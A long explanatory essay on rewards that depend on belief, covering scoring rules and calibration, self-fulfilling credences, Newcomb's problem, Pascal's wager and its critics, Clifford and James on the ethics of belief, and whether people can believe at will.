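# Rewards that depend on what an agent believes: pragmatic reasons for belief and epistemic decision theory

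## What does it mean to be rewarded for a belief rather than an act?

A belief-contingent reward is a payoff that depends on what an agent believes, not on what the agent does or says. Such rewards are rare because only someone who could read minds could pay for the belief itself, so people who pay for an opinion usually pay for a related act or report. A bookmaker who takes a bet pays for the act of placing the stake, and a survey firm that offers a prize for good answers to a questionnaire pays for a report.

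Philosophers have argued about such rewards since at least the seventeenth century, when Blaise Pascal urged his readers to believe in God for what they might gain by it. Evidentialists hold that only evidence about whether a proposition is true can be a reason to believe it. Pragmatists about belief hold that the benefits of believing it can be reasons too. A more recent puzzle concerns agents who want only accurate beliefs, but whose beliefs change the facts they are about. The subject now also matters in practice, because people act on AI systems' forecasts and the forecasts can therefore change what happens. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect information such as whether the model treats a statement as true. A reward tied to a probe's reading comes closer to rewarding a belief than a bookmaker's payout does.

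### Acts, reports and beliefs

Suppose a woman thinks her train is about 70 percent likely to be late, and a stranger offers her a hundred dollars to say she is certain it will be. She says so, takes the money, and is still exactly as unsure as she was before. We may call her dishonest, but there is nothing wrong with her beliefs.

If the stranger can instead read minds and pays only if she really is certain, saying the words earns her nothing. To collect, she has to become certain on evidence that supports only 70 percent confidence. She will still be certain after she leaves, so she may dawdle on the way to the station and miss a train that runs on time. She can no longer satisfy the payer with one opinion and plan her day with another, so the question about her shifts from honesty to rationality.

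In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) report a two-wave survey experiment on inflation expectations around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned respondents to earn either money for accuracy or a flat fee. Under the flat fee, Democrats and Republicans gave very different answers, and the difference reversed when political control changed. Paying for accuracy shrank the difference by about 70 percent. That is a large effect on reports, but the answers alone don't show whether beliefs changed too. Some respondents may have held the moderate view all along and merely stopped giving answers that favored their party. Others may have had no settled view and thought harder once money depended on it.

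Bets only partly avoid the difficulty. A person who bets against their own opinion expects to lose money, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined degrees of belief by betting prices. On this analysis, your degree of belief in an event is *p* if *p* units is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists several ways in which price and opinion can differ. A bettor may feign an opinion to exploit someone else's inconsistent prices. A large stake on "I will sleep well tonight" may keep the bettor awake. And during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, in which case he could not have spent the money.

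In *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) treat the sleepless bettor as an instance of a general problem. Whether someone accepts a bet depends on the opinion they would have if they were in a position to bet, which may differ from the opinion they have now. The bet may cause the difference, as it does with sleep, or it may only provide information. For example, a stranger who offers a bet on a horse may know something about the horse, and accepting a bet that you are not a gambler is some evidence that you are one. Rabinowicz and Eriksson also discuss a case in which opinion stays fixed and the bet still misleads. A fair coin will decide whether the money in the bet is real, and heads means that it is counterfeit. You would refuse to bet on heads at even odds, because you could win only counterfeit money, even though you think heads and tails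 equally likely. Frank Ramsey, a founder of the modern theory of degrees of belief, had seen the general difficulty in 1926. He compared offering a bet to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge, which disturbs the field.

A payer who can read minds doesn't need a bet to find out what an agent believes, and so avoids the disturbance betting causes. But the belief may have its own effects, just as the stake on sleep does, and these remain however the payer learns of the belief.

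### Credence, evidence, chance and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). The woman on her way to the station has a credence of 0.7 that her train will be late. This is a fact about her, but in ordinary talk of "probability" people tend to confuse it with two other things. One is how strongly her evidence, the information she has that bears on the question, supports the proposition. The other is the chance of the event, an objective probability such as the one-half chance that a fair coin lands heads.

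A hypothesis's chance of being true, its probability on the evidence, and people's confidence in it can all differ. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a conjectured natural law that has a chance of 1 of being true, although the evidence gathered so far makes it look unlikely. Likewise, the evidence may count strongly against a hypothesis even though everyone is irrationally certain of it.

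A rational agent tries to match their credences to the chances. The best-known rule for this is the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle. In simplified form, an agent who knows the chance of an event, and has no information that overrides it, should have a credence equal to that chance. Someone who knows only that a coin is fair should have credence 0.5 in heads, but someone who has already seen it land heads should have credence 1. The rule is easy to follow when the chance does not depend on what anyone believes. If the chance changes with the agent's credence, the agent cannot find out the chance first and then match their credence to it.

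Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a person states or holds and how often the events occur. In Ramsey's example, if a person is always going to think about yellow toadstools in the same way, the best credence that one of them is unwholesome equals the proportion that are. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tested the calibration of weather forecasters by tabulating 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecasters put the probability at 80 percent or more, it rained only half the time.

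However, a forecaster can easily be well calibrated without being informative. Brier also printed a set of ten forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone who had given a 30 percent chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts would not have shown when rain was more likely. A measure of accuracy also has to reward forecasts for distinguishing the wet occasions from the dry ones.

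### Scoring a credence

Squared-error loss does this. It is the squared difference between a credence and the proposition's truth-value (1 if true, 0 if false), summed over propositions unless an average is stated. A lower loss is better. Most people call it the Brier score, although Brier's own formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the result. On his scale, the constant forecast of 30 percent has an average loss of 0.42 over the ten occasions, while the forecasts in his table, which changed with the weather, average 0.19.

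To see how the measure treats overconfidence, take an agent with credence 0.7 in rain who considers moving to credence 1. If she stays at 0.7, her loss is 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. She weights the two by her own credences:

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

If she moves to 1, she loses nothing if it rains and a full point if it stays dry:

0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30

By her own lights, then, certainty would cost her an extra 0.09. The same holds for any other move. For an agent with credence *p*, the expected loss from adopting credence *x* is

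*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)²

Changing *x* does not affect the term *p*(1 − *p*), which does not contain it. The other term is zero when *x* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so she does best to stay at *p*.

A proper scoring rule is a rule for scoring credences under which an agent who cannot affect the outcome expects the best score from its actual credence. It is strictly proper if no other credence does equally well, as with squared-error loss. Some rules that look just as reasonable are not proper. If the loss is the plain distance from the truth, an agent with credence 0.7 expects a loss of 0.42 from keeping that credence and 0.30 from moving to 1, so it expects to do better by exaggerating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives a stranger example, with three propositions of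 which exactly one is true. An agent with credence 1/3 in each has a total distance of 4/3 from the truth, while an agent with credence 0 in each has a total distance of only 1, whichever proposition is true. Under that rule, an agent does better to be certain that all three are false, even though one of them has to be true.

Brier was concerned with what forecasters report. Under cruder grading systems, he wrote, they could gain by "playing the system" and forecast something other than what they thought would occur. Philosophers later used rules like his to evaluate beliefs themselves. Epistemic decision theory applies decision theory to the choice of credences, with a scoring rule for accuracy replacing money or happiness as the only measure of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the approach and its central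 theorem. If the measure of accuracy is continuous and strictly proper, then for any set of credences that violates the laws of probability, there is another set that obeys them and is more accurate in every possible state of the world. If a set already obeys the laws, no alternative is more accurate in every state. The theorem thus derives a familiar requirement of rationality from accuracy alone, without appealing to bets or their payoffs.

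All of this reasoning assumes that changing a credence doesn't change the probability of the event. In the two sums above, the agent's credence went from 0.7 to 1 while the weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. That is surely right for rain, which doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) says that proper scoring rules give experts an incentive to report their beliefs accurately "assuming predictions cannot influence outcomes". The formal definition of a proper rule makes the same assumption. Write *S*(*p*, *q*) for the expected score of prediction *p* when the outcomes follow the probabilities *q*, with higher scores better. A rule is proper if *S*(*q*, *q*) ≥ *S*(*p*, *q*) for every *p* and *q*. Both sides use the same *q*, so the definition treats the outcome probabilities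 as independent of the expert's prediction.

Suppose instead that the proposition is "I will pass my driving test", and that nerves matter so much that a candidate with credence 0.7 has a 0.7 chance of passing, while a candidate who is certain of passing is sure to pass. Credence 0.7 still has an expected loss of 0.21, but certainty now has a loss of 0. The scoring rule is the same as before, but moving from 0.7 to certainty, which raised the agent's expected loss by 0.09 in the case of rain, now lowers it by 0.21 and leaves her with a true belief.

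### Newcomb's problem

If different credences go together with different outcomes, an agent has to decide which outcomes count in favour of a given credence. Decision theorists disagree about the parallel question for acts. Their standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

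| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory, the agent weights each outcome by its probability given that she performs the act. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, whichever way people choose, the expected value is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, so she should take one. Under causal decision theory, the agent counts only what her act can bring about. The contents of the opaque box are already fixed, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether or not the money is there, so she should take both.

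In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists argue that it is better to produce good outcomes than to produce signs of them. The main objection is that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that taking one box is irrational even if those who do it prosper.

In most decisions the two theories agree. Studying makes a student more likely to pass and is also evidence that the student will pass, so both theories recommend it. They also agree about a credence that causes the outcome it is correlated with, such as the driving candidate's confidence. They disagree about a credence that is correlated with a good outcome but does not help cause it.

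### Four kinds of case

We can sort the cases by that difference, by who or what supplies the reward, and by whether the belief affects the fact it is about.

- An outsider pays for the belief: an eccentric billionaire will hand you a million dollars once you are convinced that the prime numbers run out.
- The belief changes the chance of its own truth: a cancer patient's firm expectation of surviving makes survival more likely.
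- The belief changes other facts: a parent's trust in a teenage son keeps their relationship intact.
- The belief is only a sign of the facts: a gene produces both good health and a cheerful certainty of being healthy.

The billionaire comes from a puzzle discussed in *Rationality and the Belief in a Greatest Prime* (Crocker, 2016). The puzzle isolates the influence of money unusually well because you know Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, and no payment can change how many there are. Whatever else the million dollars gives you, it gives you no evidence for a greatest prime. Pascal's wager is a similar offer with God in the billionaire's place, except that the one offering the reward exists only if the belief is true.

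The patient and the parent both come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010), and the patient is the harder of the two to classify. The philosopher William James wrote in 1896 of cases "where faith in a fact can help create the fact". If the patient knows that confidence improves the odds, this knowledge is some evidence of survival, and an evidentialist might accept the belief on that ground. But the size of the effect limits how much confidence the evidence justifies. Suppose, for illustration, that doubtful patients have a 0.4 chance of surviving and firmly confident ones a 0.6 chance. A confident patient who knows these figures has evidence for a credence of 0.6. Firm confidence is more like 0.95, and since the evidence doesn't support the difference, the patient holds the extra confidence only for its benefit.

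A parent comes home to a suspicious smell, and the son says it is only incense. Believing him protects the relationship but does not change what caused the smell. The reward here is affection, but it could also be greater accuracy in the agent's other beliefs. If a belief changes facts about which the agent has other credences, then a less accurate credence in one proposition may make many of the others more accurate. In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves built some well-known puzzles on that possibility.

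The gene is a made-up example modelled on the medical versions of Newcomb's problem, in which one underlying condition causes both a behaviour and a state of health. An agent who reasons evidentially has reason to welcome the certainty, because most people who have it are healthy, but an agent who reasons causally sees no benefit in acquiring it, because doing so would not change their genes.

When someone else pays you for a belief, the belief may cause the payment or only be evidence of it, depending on when the payment is made. If a billionaire reads your mind tomorrow and then pays you a million, your belief causes the payment. If the billionaire instead scanned your brain yesterday, predicted what you would come to believe, and immediately paid or withheld the million, you face a version of Newcomb's problem, because your belief is evidence of whether you were paid but can't affect it.

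## Does Pascal's wager make belief in God rational?

Blaise Pascal, a French mathematician who helped found probability theory, left his wager among unfinished notes published as *Pensées* in 1670, after his death. He thinks reason cannot settle whether God exists, so instead of offering a proof, he asks what a person stands to gain or lose by betting either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* distinguishes several arguments in the passage, of which the second and third each address a weakness in the one before.

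### From a safe bet to an infinite prize

Pascal begins with a bet that apparently cannot lose: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing."

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Gain everything | Life as it was |
| Wager against God | Misery | Life as it was |

The worst result of wagering for God is as good as the best result of wagering against, and if God exists, wagering for is far better. This is stronger than ordinary dominance, which compares two options only within each possible state of the world. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem dominates only in the ordinary sense, so the correlation between choice and forecast still matters. In Pascal's wager, no correlation between the bet and God's existence could make wagering for God worse than wagering against.

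Pascal imagines an opponent who objects that "I may perhaps wager too much". The bettor gives up time and pleasures to live a religious life, and if there is no God (the right-hand column), gets nothing in return.

Pascal answers by counting worldly life as a stake. Suppose that God is as likely to exist as not, and that the bet costs one life. If the prize were two lives, the expected return would be ½ × 2 = 1, the same as the stake, so accepting and refusing would be equally reasonable. If the prize were three lives, the expected return would be 1.5, and refusing would be a mistake. Since the prize is an eternity of happiness, refusing is a much larger mistake.

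Pascal seems to get the figure of one half from our ignorance about God. But two possibilities need not be equally likely. Nobody concludes that a lottery ticket has an even chance of winning because it must either win or lose. We know something about lotteries, while Pascal thinks we know nothing about God, but it isn't clear that complete ignorance calls for a credence of one half. In any case, many readers have some other credence, and the argument so far gives them no reason to bet.

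An infinite prize removes the need for even odds. In the table below, *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ stand for any finite values.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

For a person with credence *p* in God, the expected values are

wagering for God: *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₁ = ∞

wagering against God: *p* × *f*₂ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₃, which is finite

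If the prize were finite, the size of *p* would matter. Someone who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that God exists would need a prize of more than a million lives to justify staking one. An infinite prize outweighs the stake at any credence above zero, unless the credence is infinitely small. This is the argument philosophers usually call Pascal's wager. It rests on three premises: the table is correct, a rational person's credence in God is above zero, and a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected value.

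The wager gives no reason to believe to a person whose credence in God is exactly zero, because infinity times zero counts as zero in this arithmetic. Some atheists may have that credence, for instance because they think the idea of an all-powerful and perfectly good being is contradictory. But a credence of zero means being as sure that there is no God as that there is no greatest prime, and most doubters are not that sure.

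### What the bettor actually chooses

Pascal's opponent accepts the calculation but still cannot believe. Pascal tells him to act as if he believed, as others in his position have done, by taking holy water and having masses said. This is meant to weaken the passions that keep him from believing. Pascal says it will "naturally make you believe, and deaden your acuteness". The French for the last phrase, *vous abêtira*, literally means "will make you a beast".

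To wager for God is to take up a way of life that fosters belief and to keep to it until death. Anything else, including putting the question off, counts as wagering against God, which is why Pascal can insist that nobody can decline to bet. Whether this way of life produces belief is a question for psychology, but the answer hardly affects the expected-value calculation, since a method with a one percent chance of success still has infinite expected value. Pascal's defenders can add that God might reward a sincere attempt that failed.

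The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* distinguishes having reason to think a proposition true from having reason to bring about belief in it. Pascal offers only the second kind of reason. If he is right, it is rational to go to mass, and someone who does so may come to believe in God while still having no evidence that God exists.

### Rival gods

In 1746 the French philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason in the same way. Pascal's table has one column for God, but if reason can decide nothing here, there should be columns for many possible gods. The gods that cause trouble for the wager are those who offer an infinite reward on terms that conflict with Pascal's. A god who offers only a finite reward does not affect the calculation, and neither does one who would also save Pascal's Catholics.

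The most awkward rival for the wager is a god who rewards honest doubt and shuts out people who talk themselves into faith for gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions a similar figure, Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. Even James, who defends religious faith in *The Will to Believe* (1896), supposes that we would enjoy denying Pascal's converts their reward if we were in God's place.

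| | Pascal's God exists | A god who rewards honest doubt exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivate belief | ∞ | finite | finite |
| Stay in honest doubt | finite | ∞ | finite |

For anyone with a credence above zero in each god, both rows now have infinite expected value. Some defenders of the wager reply that choosing some religion is still better than choosing none, just as a donkey between two bales of hay should eat either one rather than starve. This reply might work if every possible god rewarded some kind of faith, but here one of them rewards people who have no faith.

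A better reply, proposed by George Schlesinger, is that when several options have infinite expected value, we should choose the one most likely to bring the infinite reward. Someone who thinks Pascal's God is more likely to exist than a god who rewards doubt should then cultivate belief.

This is a sensible rule, but it changes the argument. To see how, suppose that both gods offer the same enormous finite prize *N*, and that a religious life costs *c*. With credence *p* in Pascal's God and *q* in his rival, and nothing else at stake, cultivating belief has an expected value of *pN* − *c* and honest doubt has one of *qN*. The difference is

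(*p* − *q*)*N* − *c*

If *p* and *q* are equal, the size of the prize makes no difference, and a religious life only adds sacrifices. If *q* is larger, the same reasoning favors doubt. The bettor therefore needs grounds for thinking *p* is larger than *q*, but Pascal began by saying that reason can decide nothing about God.

Defenders have offered several such grounds. Jeff Jordan would dismiss outlandish gods that have no tradition behind them. James Franklin argues that Pascal was writing for worldly Parisians around 1660, for whom only Catholicism and atheism were credible, though Paul Saka replies that such people knew about Judaism, Islam and several kinds of Protestantism. William Lycan and Schlesinger argue that scientists prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, and that an absolutely perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than a god with arbitrary tastes. Their argument counts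 against a god who saves only those who contemplate his favourite number, but much less against one who values honesty, since that is hardly an arbitrary taste in a perfect being.

J. L. Mackie raised the possibility that God has already chosen whom to save, whatever they do. In that case, going to mass could not change anyone's fate. But if the chosen tend to be believers, faith would be a sign of salvation, and the wager would become a version of Newcomb's problem.

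### Every act has infinite value

Antony Duff and Alan Hájek found a difficulty that needs no rival gods. Suppose that you toss a fair coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. The expected value is

½ × ∞ + ½ × (a finite value) = ∞

which is no lower than that of wagering outright. The same goes for wagering only if your lottery ticket wins. It even goes for ignoring Pascal and eating a hamburger, as long as there is some chance that you will find faith later anyway. A person who works hard at avoiding belief might fail, so that plan has infinite expected value too. Pascal's premises thus don't favour going to mass over anything else.

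Rejecting the premises doesn't entirely remove the problem. If you give even a tiny credence to Pascal's description of your situation, the infinite prize enters your calculations, and every act again has infinite expected value. If you also allow for an infinitely bad outcome, such as hell, the sum may be ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

Bradley Monton replied that if a coin lands tails, you are back where you started. If tossing it was rational before, it is rational again, and if you keep tossing, you are certain to get heads eventually. But in Robertson's example, you roll a four-sided die, then a nine-sided one, then a sixteen-sided one, and so on, wagering for God as soon as a particular face comes up. The chance of getting that face shrinks so fast that even with endless rolls, you have only a one-half chance of ever wagering for God. Kenny Easwaran and Monton answered with an idealized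 agent who can roll uncountably many times, but it is hard to see why what happens to that agent should guide someone who can't.

Schlesinger's tie-breaker deals with the problem more directly by favoring the option with the greater chance of salvation. Wagering outright gives you a chance *p* of salvation if the method works, while tossing the coin first gives you *p*/2. Roy Sorensen objected that the principle is ad hoc, because the two options have equal expected value, which is the standard Pascal relies on. Paul Bartha has since given the principle a firmer basis in a theory that compares ratios of utilities instead of totals.

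Some philosophers object to the infinite prize. Decision theorists usually assume a continuity axiom, which says that if you prefer *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, then some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good to you as *B*. If *A* is salvation, *B* is a dollar and *C* is nothing, and salvation is infinitely valuable, then any nonzero chance of salvation is better than the dollar and a zero chance is worse, so no gamble is exactly as good. Pascal's table thus violates an axiom behind the expected-utility rule he applies to it. Hájek and Sorensen reply that rational preferences need not satisfy the axiom. Bartha lists several philosophers who have instead given up on infinite utility, and several who have tried to restate the wager without it.

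If the prize is huge but finite, or is an infinite number that shrinks when halved, the coin toss is worse than wagering outright. But either kind of prize also means that something could be better than salvation, whereas Pascal writes that "unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it". Michael Rota answers that salvation could be the best thing possible for human beings even if we can conceive of something greater.

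Rota's own version of the wager assigns no numerical values to the outcomes. It requires only that salvation be much better than what an unbeliever gets if God exists, that a religious life be at most slightly worse than a secular one if God doesn't exist, and that the person's credence in God be at least one half. This seems to me the most defensible form of the argument, because anyone with a credence above one half must also think each incompatible god less likely. But it doesn't apply to people who think God improbable, and Pascal needed the infinite reward to persuade them.

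### Clifford's rule and James's reply

Pascal concedes that his regime may dull the mind. The English mathematician W. K. Clifford thought no one had the right to do this to themselves. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), he describes a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship that is about to carry emigrants. An overhaul would be expensive. The owner reminds himself that the ship has survived many voyages, trusts in Providence to protect the families on board, and is sincerely convinced by the time it sails that it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths, and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford's general rule is that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

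The shipowner stifled his doubts and risked other people's lives. Either fact might explain why we condemn him, without a general rule about belief. Clifford condemns all unsupported beliefs because he thinks no belief is private. He argues that even an otherwise harmless unsupported belief weakens the believer's habit of testing things, and that the believer's friends grow careless about the truth in turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is itself a moral pragmatic argument, since Clifford objects to credulity because of what it does to society. A critic can therefore reply that if the harm is what makes such beliefs wrong, a belief that does great good and very little harm might be an exception.

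James looks for exceptions of a limited kind. He allows desire to decide between two hypotheses only if the evidence cannot, and only if the choice is what he calls a genuine option, which has to meet three conditions:

- It is living: both hypotheses appeal to the person as real possibilities. For his audience, he thought, the choice between agnosticism and Christianity was living, but the choice between theosophy and Islam was not.
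- It is forced: there is no way of not choosing. "Take your umbrella or go without it" is not forced, because you can stay at home.
- It is momentous: the opportunity is unique, a great deal is at stake, and the decision is hard to reverse. His example is an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole.

Most scientific questions don't meet these conditions, and James agrees with Clifford that scientists should wait for evidence. He also thinks Pascal's wager doesn't meet them for anyone with no prior inclination to believe in masses and holy water.

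Against Clifford, James argues that we have two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that they can conflict. A little arithmetic shows what is at issue. Suppose that a true belief is worth *T*, a false one costs *E*, and suspending judgment is worth nothing. Believing is then worthwhile when *pT* is greater than (1 − *p*)*E*, or in other words when

*p* > *E*/(*T* + *E*)

If an error is as bad as a truth is good, the threshold is one half. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. Evidence bears on *p*, but not on how to weigh *T* against *E*. James thinks Clifford's high threshold expresses a fear of being duped, and compares him to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

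I find this persuasive, but it supports a lower threshold for every question, not only for the ones where we hope for a particular answer. James relies on the living-option condition to exclude other cases, and which options are living depends largely on how a person was brought up. His argument would permit one person to believe in Christianity and another in Islam on the same evidence. He accepts something like this result. He claims only a right to believe, and asks believers and doubters to respect each other's choices.

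James also gives examples in which waiting for evidence prevents the truth from coming about. A man will make few friends if he won't assume that people like him until they prove it. A few robbers can loot a whole train because each passenger doubts that the others would join in resisting. In such cases believing something helps to make it true, but believing in God cannot help to make God exist. For religion James needs a different claim, that evidence of God may be available only to those who meet the hypothesis half-way. This may be true, but believers in almost any religion could say the same of theirs. Pascal's convert would also be badly placed to judge the evidence when it came, because the regime has dulled his critical faculties.

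Clifford also says that it is often our duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify belief, partly because acting can produce better evidence. The lonely man could be friendly without being convinced that anyone likes him. James, in a footnote, measures belief by action, so for him a ban on believing is also a ban on acting as a believer would. If Clifford is right that people can act on a claim without believing it, many of James's examples show only that people should sometimes act before they are sure.

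James's case of the mountain climber is harder to answer in this way. It comes from another essay, *The Sentiment of Rationality*, and Lee (1999) quotes it in *Self-Verifying Beliefs*. A climber in the Alps can escape only by making a terrible leap. He has never tried anything like it, so he has no evidence that he can do it. If he is hopeful and confident, his feet are steadier and he gets across. But if he has just read Clifford and thinks it sinful to trust an untested assumption, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair, and falls.

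Clifford could tell the climber to jump without believing that he will succeed, since staying put is fatal. But a climber who jumps without that belief trembles, and deciding to jump doesn't steady him as the belief would. Clifford's best remaining reply is that the climber needs only steady nerves, which a person can sometimes have without being convinced that he will succeed.

### Beliefs that pay only if true, and beliefs that pay either way

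The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a pragmatic argument truth-dependent if the believer gets the benefit only when the belief is true, and truth-independent if the believer gets it either way. The wager with an infinite prize is truth-dependent, because without God there is no heaven. The billionaire's offer to pay for belief in a greatest prime is truth-independent. Cleanthes, a character in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, also gives a truth-independent argument when he recommends religion, even in a corrupted form, because belief in an afterlife supports morality.

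In a truth-dependent argument, a belief brings a benefit *B* only if it is true. Its expected benefit is *pB*, where *p* is the agent's credence in the belief, so it falls as the evidence gets worse. In a truth-independent argument, the belief brings *B* either way, and the expected benefit is *pB* + (1 − *p*)*B* = *B*, whatever the evidence. Pascal's infinite prize makes a truth-dependent argument nearly as insensitive to evidence as a truth-independent one, since only a credence of zero, or one infinitely close to zero, can defeat it.

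Pascal ends with a truth-independent argument. He promises that the convert will become honest, humble, grateful and generous, will lose only "poisonous pleasures", and will "gain in this life". If that is true, even the worst outcome of wagering for God is better than the best outcome of wagering against. The argument then needs no infinite prize, and it applies even to someone who is certain that there is no God. It depends, however, on whether religious practice makes an unbeliever's life better, and does so more than another religion or a secular life of generosity would.

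The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes James's argument as truth-independent too, which fits his statement that religion makes us "better off even now" if we believe. But he also says that the sceptic who waits loses the good "if it be true", which makes the benefit depend on the truth of religion. James could drop that condition if believers are better off whether or not God exists, but he would then be recommending religion for its effects on the believer, much as Cleanthes does.

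The climber doesn't fit neatly into either class. His confidence saves him only if it proves correct, so the benefit is truth-dependent. But unlike Pascal's bettor, he can't calculate the expected benefit from a fixed *p*, because his chance of landing safely depends on how confident he is.

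## Can people come to believe something because it pays?

James's climber would be safer if he were sure of making the leap, but knowing this doesn't make him sure. Anyone who hopes to collect the billionaire's million for believing in a greatest prime has the same problem. The epistemologist William Alston made the point by imagining an offer of $500 million to believe that the United States is still a British colony. He doubted that anyone, even someone who cared much more about the money than about the truth, could earn it by deciding to believe.

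Doxastic voluntarism is the view that people can, at least sometimes, believe at will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) explains that the dispute is mostly about direct control, the power to bring something about "just like that", as when you picture a pink elephant. Few philosophers now think we have this power over belief, but nearly all agree that we have some indirect control, because we choose what to read, whom to spend time with and which evidence to look at. Alston compared this indirect control with lowering one's blood pressure, which takes months and may not work. Pascal's advice to go to mass also relies on indirect control.

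Sharon Ryan replies that failing to earn a reward doesn't show a lack of control. When she drives past a mother and child, she is free to run them over, yet she couldn't do it for a million dollars. But Ryan doesn't want to run them over, even for the money, whereas the person in Alston's example would gladly believe and still can't, which looks more like inability than reluctance.

### Changing the fact to change the belief

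Some beliefs are easy to acquire for money. In Richard Feldman's example, if someone pays you to believe that your office lights are off, you can go to your office and switch them off. You have about as much control over this belief as you have over most acts, but you exercise it by deciding to flip a switch, not by deciding to believe. The belief follows from what you see. This method works only for facts you can change, so it doesn't help with beliefs about prime numbers or the existence of God.

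Sometimes the threat or offer itself supplies the evidence. Jonathan Bennett, in *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, imagines threatening to kick someone on both shins unless they believe him capable of making threats. The victim believes it at once, but only because they have just heard him make one. In Rik Peels's example, the mind-reading Dr. Transparent promises you $10 if, within a minute, you come to believe that you will receive $10. You will be right whether you believe that you will receive the money or that you won't. Peels argues that you could form the first belief at will, partly for the money, and be rational in doing so.

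This may be the best candidate for a belief that someone acquires directly because it pays. But it works only because Dr. Transparent chose a proposition that your belief would make true. Bennett excludes such help, since he asks whether an inducement can produce a belief immediately, without giving the person evidence for it or getting them to do something else that leads to it.

### Williams's argument

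Bernard Williams thought this impossible in principle. In the essay "Deciding to Believe", Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, contrasts believing with blushing. Perhaps nobody can blush at will, but that is only a fact about human bodies, and we can imagine someone who blushes as easily as others hold their breath. Belief is different, he says, because beliefs "aim at truth": to believe something is to take it to be true. The argument turns on what a person who had believed at will would know afterwards. A course handout by Selim Berker, *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), reconstructs it in steps, which come roughly to this:

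1. If people could acquire beliefs at will, they would be able to know that they could.
2. To know it, they would have to be able to recognize some particular belief as one they had acquired at will.
3. Someone who acquires a belief at will does so whether or not it is true.
4. Nobody can hold a belief, and so take it to be true, while knowing that they acquired it in that way and have no other basis for it.

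Someone who decided one night to believe that there is a greatest prime, in exchange for a million dollars, would lose the belief the next morning if they remembered that they held it only because of that decision.

Barbara Winters rejects the first step, since a person might have an ability without realizing it. Bennett attacks the second with an imaginary community, the Credamites, who can will themselves to believe something, but only when they already have some evidence on each side, and who then forget that they did so. If a friend tells a Credamite what he did, the Credamite either rejects the story or accepts it, and if he accepts it he usually loses the belief and recovers the memory. Every Credamite therefore knows that he sometimes believes at will, although he can never point to a current example. Berker offers a more familiar parallel: you know that you forget things, but you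 can't name anything that you currently forget. The Credamites remember the act once the belief has gone, which answers the possible objection that forgetting isn't an action and that we know what we can do from doing it.

Bennett also objects that the argument would rule out too much. Someone who got a belief from a hypnotist would be in the same position afterwards, yet Williams accepts that hypnotists can produce beliefs. So the argument explains why a belief acquired for a reward is unstable if the person remembers how they acquired it, but not why nobody can acquire such a belief simply by deciding to.

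Williams also argues from perception. He says a state counts as a belief about the world only if people regularly come to be in it because of how things are, and a state they could produce at will would lack that connection. Bennett answers that most beliefs must arise this way, but a few exceptions could still count as beliefs because of how they combine with a person's desires and other beliefs.

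On Pamela Hieronymi's account, believing that there is a greatest prime means having settled whether there is one. The million dollars bears on a different question, whether the belief would be worth having. You can answer yes to that question and be no closer to answering the first. This seems a better explanation of why Alston's offer fails than one that depends on what people remember, though it assumes that believing means settling a question.

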